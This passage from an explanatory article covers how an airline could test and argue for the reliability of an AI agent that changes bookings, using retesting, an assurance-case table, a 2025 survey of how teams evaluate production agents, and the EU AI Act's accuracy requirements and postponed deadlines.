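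**Retesting.** After a change to the model, prompt, tools or rules, the airline should run the old and new versions on the same scenarios and compare the results scenario by scenario, because an average could hide a new fault. Song gives the example of a release that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but breaks a compliance rule in 4% of cases. A new model could affect every behaviour, so the airline should repeat the full test plan, including a new random sample. After correcting a spelling in one error message, it probably needs to rerun only the related scenarios.

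### Connecting the evidence to a claim

Even if the agent passes all of these tests, someone still has to explain why the results show that it is fit for use. An assurance case is a written argument that divides a claim into smaller claims, gives the evidence for each, and states the assumptions that connect them. Pan, Hong and Xie use a version called a reliability case, which covers the system's intended function, operating conditions, definition of failure, measurements, tests, monitoring and limits.

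The airline's main claim might be: "For requests in English to change a single-passenger booking, at least 99% of runs end in either the correct change and refund or a justified handover to staff, and no automatic refund exceeds €100." The argument for it could look like this.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules describe what the airline owes | Review by fares and customer service staff | A passenger pays a fee after the airline moved her flight |
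| The agent follows the rules in at least 99% of requests | 299 random requests without a failure | The sample left out a common type of request |
| The grader recognises failures | It caught the planted errors | Staff find a wrong refund that it passed |
| No automatic refund exceeds €100 | Tests of the cap and a review of the agent's credentials | The agent can pay through another service |
| The evidence describes the current system | A record of the model, prompt, tool and rule versions | The provider changes the model |

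If a passenger writes in German, the claim doesn't cover her, so the harness should pass her request to staff. If the provider replaces the model, the second claim loses its support, but the staff review of the rules still stands. The airline can then see which work it must repeat.

The structure of an assurance case can also make a weak argument look strong. The team that writes it usually wants to release the system, so a reviewer from outside the team should look for evidence against each claim. The reviewer also has to check the connections between claims. For example, if the grader misses half of the failures, the 299 clean runs no longer support a 99% success rate, even though the test report is accurate.

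### What practitioners do

Few teams appear to test this thoroughly. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use, gathered between April and November 2025.

Most teams restrict what the agent does instead of trying to prove that it is reliable. Of the 60 systems with data on steps, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agent followed a workflow that the developers had largely set in advance. Several teams gave their agents read-only access or tested the agents' changes in a sandbox first.

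The survey also asked how teams evaluate their agents. The 31 answers, in which teams could choose several methods, were:

| Method | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| People check the output | 74% |
| A language model judges it | 52% |
| Programs apply fixed rules | 42% |

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Some had little choice because, for example, an AI agent's mistakes in insurance work may be discovered only when somebody loses money or approval for a patient is late.

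Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. In some systems, experts reviewed the responses on which the judge had low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because a model's confidence can be a poor predictor of its mistakes.

These figures are a rough guide to practice in 2025. Many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks, and even a random sample of 31 would only narrow the share using human checks to between about 57% and 86%. Models have improved greatly since then, so teams may now allow more steps. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues didn't audit the systems directly, so the survey can't show whether limiting steps or adding reviewers reduced failures.

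### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The article sets no minimum accuracy or number of test runs, so a provider has to justify its own threshold. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements.

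The Act originally applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

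Changing flights isn't on the Act's list, so the airline's agent probably isn't a high-risk system. The airline may still have to pay for the agent's mistakes. Pan, Hong and Xie cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger about bereavement fares.
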